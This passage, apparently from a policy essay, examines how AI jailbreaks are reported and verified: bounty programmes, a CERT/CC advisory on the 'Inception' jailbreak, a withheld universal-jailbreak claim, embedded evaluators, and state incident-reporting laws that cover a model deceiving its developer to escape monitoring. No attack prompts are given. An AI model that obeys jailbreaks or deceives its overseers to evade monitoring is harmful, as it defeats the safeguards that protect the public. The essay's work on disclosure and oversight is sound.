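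They overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak concerning chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a public form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. The form doesn't cover narrow jailbreaks or chemical weapons, so part of the gap remains.

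### Anthropic's two programmes

Anthropic opened a second reporting programme when Fable 5 returned in July. The programme covers cyber jailbreaks of the model, and its rules differ sharply from those in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

| | Open cyber programme | Closed bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Anyone | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts |
| What it covers | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Mainly universal jailbreaks on biological threats |
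| NDA | None | Required |
| Publication | Allowed after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Telling other developers | Explicitly allowed | Unclear |
| Payment | None | Up to $35,000 |
| Grading | By Anthropic, which has published a draft scale | By Anthropic, at its "sole criteria and discretion" |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the level of risk does. After the export controls, Anthropic needed to show that it took cyber reports seriously. The timing supports this explanation, but biology may also call for more secrecy. A software exploit loses much of its value once people install the patch, but there is no equivalent fix once instructions for making a biological weapon are published.

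The open programme produces better public evidence because finders can eventually disclose their work, but the closed one gives them a stronger reason to spend weeks searching. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market. An open programme that also paid would have both advantages, though Anthropic would probably have to read many more bad reports.

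A developer can also mark a problem as solved when it is not. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) described a technique called Inception in general terms. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a short Greek summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* article, reports that a researcher who had worked with CERT staff retested a jailbreak of the same name. Anthropic had marked it "resolved", but the researcher said that the same prompts still worked on Claude and that the company had not answered. The account is second-hand and one-sided, and Anthropic may have meant something narrower by "resolved". An independent retest could quickly show whether the prompts still work.

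### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

In June 2026 the hacker Pliny announced that they had "liberated" Fable 5. In July they claimed to have a jailbreak for all major models but did not release it. That was the safer choice, but it left outsiders with almost nothing to assess.

The claim could be true. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, says it has found universal jailbreaks in models from every leading developer. A single technique that works on all those models would be much rarer, and FAR.AI's toolkit failed that month against two of the four models it tested. Pliny's reputation makes the claim more plausible, but the June announcement, which Anthropic disputed, is a reason for caution.

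An unpublished claim like this can justify an investigation, and a developer could reasonably ask Pliny for a private demonstration. The claim can't support a severity rating or a headline that every major model is broken, because nobody else knows which requests the technique unblocks, how often it works or whether the answers are correct.

Without publishing the prompt, Pliny could have made the claim much stronger by naming the model versions, publishing a hash of the prompt and letting a neutral tester try the technique on new tasks. No developer or independent tester appears to have publicly confirmed or refuted the claim. The lack of a public response is weak evidence either way, because a company that had quietly fixed the problem would have little reason to announce it.

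### The independent checkers

CAISI has the technical staff and government access to check a claim like Amazon's, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls. It has not published its findings on Fable 5. On June 30 Anthropic promised to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for independent testing. That should give officials more evidence, but Anthropic would still decide which jailbreaks are significant.

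The UK's AISI has a stronger public record, and its results have often embarrassed developers. But it too relies on companies for early access, and most of what outsiders know about its tests of Fable 5 comes from Anthropic's system card.

Since autumn 2026, some evaluators have worked inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

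An evaluator with access to a company's logs could answer questions that outsiders can't, such as which model wrote the text in Pliny's screenshots, but only if the logs exist and the evaluator's agreement with the company covers the question. The companies also chose these evaluators and could presumably decline to renew their agreements.

CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It accepts a report, contacts every affected vendor and publishes an advisory after an agreed delay, so no single company can suppress the finding. Its 2025 notice on two jailbreaks shows that the process can work for AI models. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems directly into this process. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers respond.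 Even with coordination, someone still has to test how reliable a jailbreak is and what it adds to an attacker's capability.

In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for software flaws and validate the findings, as Moussouris describes in a post. It could help verify flaws that models find in other people's code, which is a different task from verifying jailbreaks.

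### CNAS's standing process

CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to run a permanent process for handling jailbreaks. They would rate each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. They would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead, inform other agencies of new findings and authorise public disclosure in a safe form.

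Such a process would have been useful in June, when less than two days passed between Jassy's call and the order. Tests on other models could have shown whether Fable 5 was unusual, if officials had waited for the results before acting.

The plan's last step is weak because the agencies that judged the evidence would also control what the public learned about it. The NSA gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign systems, so it may want to keep some techniques secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave instead propose an independent clearinghouse, which would notify governments and all affected developers at once, and later publish how many jailbreaks it had received, how severe they were and how long each developer took to fix them. The clearinghouse would have less power than a government agency to make companies cooperate. The two plans could be combined, with the clearinghouse receiving reports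 and government laboratories testing the most dangerous jailbreaks.

### What developers have to report by law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
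- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A jailbreak alone is therefore not reportable, and even one used in an attack would rarely qualify. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also act without meaningful human oversight. The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 passed the financial threshold, but people appear to have directed it, so it probably would not have counted even if a leading model had helped them.

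The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general type. A developer therefore couldn't use this exclusion by showing that competitors' models give the same dangerous answer, which was Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 in June.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. New York modelled its law closely on California's, so a jailbreak alone probably won't count as a critical safety incident there either. Disasters may become known sooner under both laws, but neither is likely to produce a public record of ordinary jailbreaks.

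### What a developer or finder should publish

- The exact model version, the dates, the harness and whether the safeguards were on.
- Every attempt, including failures, and what the model received in hints, tools and human help.
- Who checked the output, how they checked it and who paid them.
- The other models and tools tried on the same task, with the same budget and number of attempts.
- For a large set of flaws, the numbers of candidates, reviewed findings, false positives and patches, with the maintainers' severity ratings.
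- For anything too dangerous to release, a hash that someone else has recorded, a date for publication and the name of an outsider who reproduced the result.

### What a journalist should ask before writing that a model enabled an attack

- What connects this model to this attack, apart from the style of the code, its speed or the attacker's own boasts?
- Which steps did the model perform, and which did people or ordinary tools perform?
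- Did its output work on the real target, and who confirmed that?
- Could the attacker have done the same with another model, a public exploit or a standard scanner?
- Has the person making the claim seen the evidence, or only heard about it?
- What does that person gain if readers believe it?
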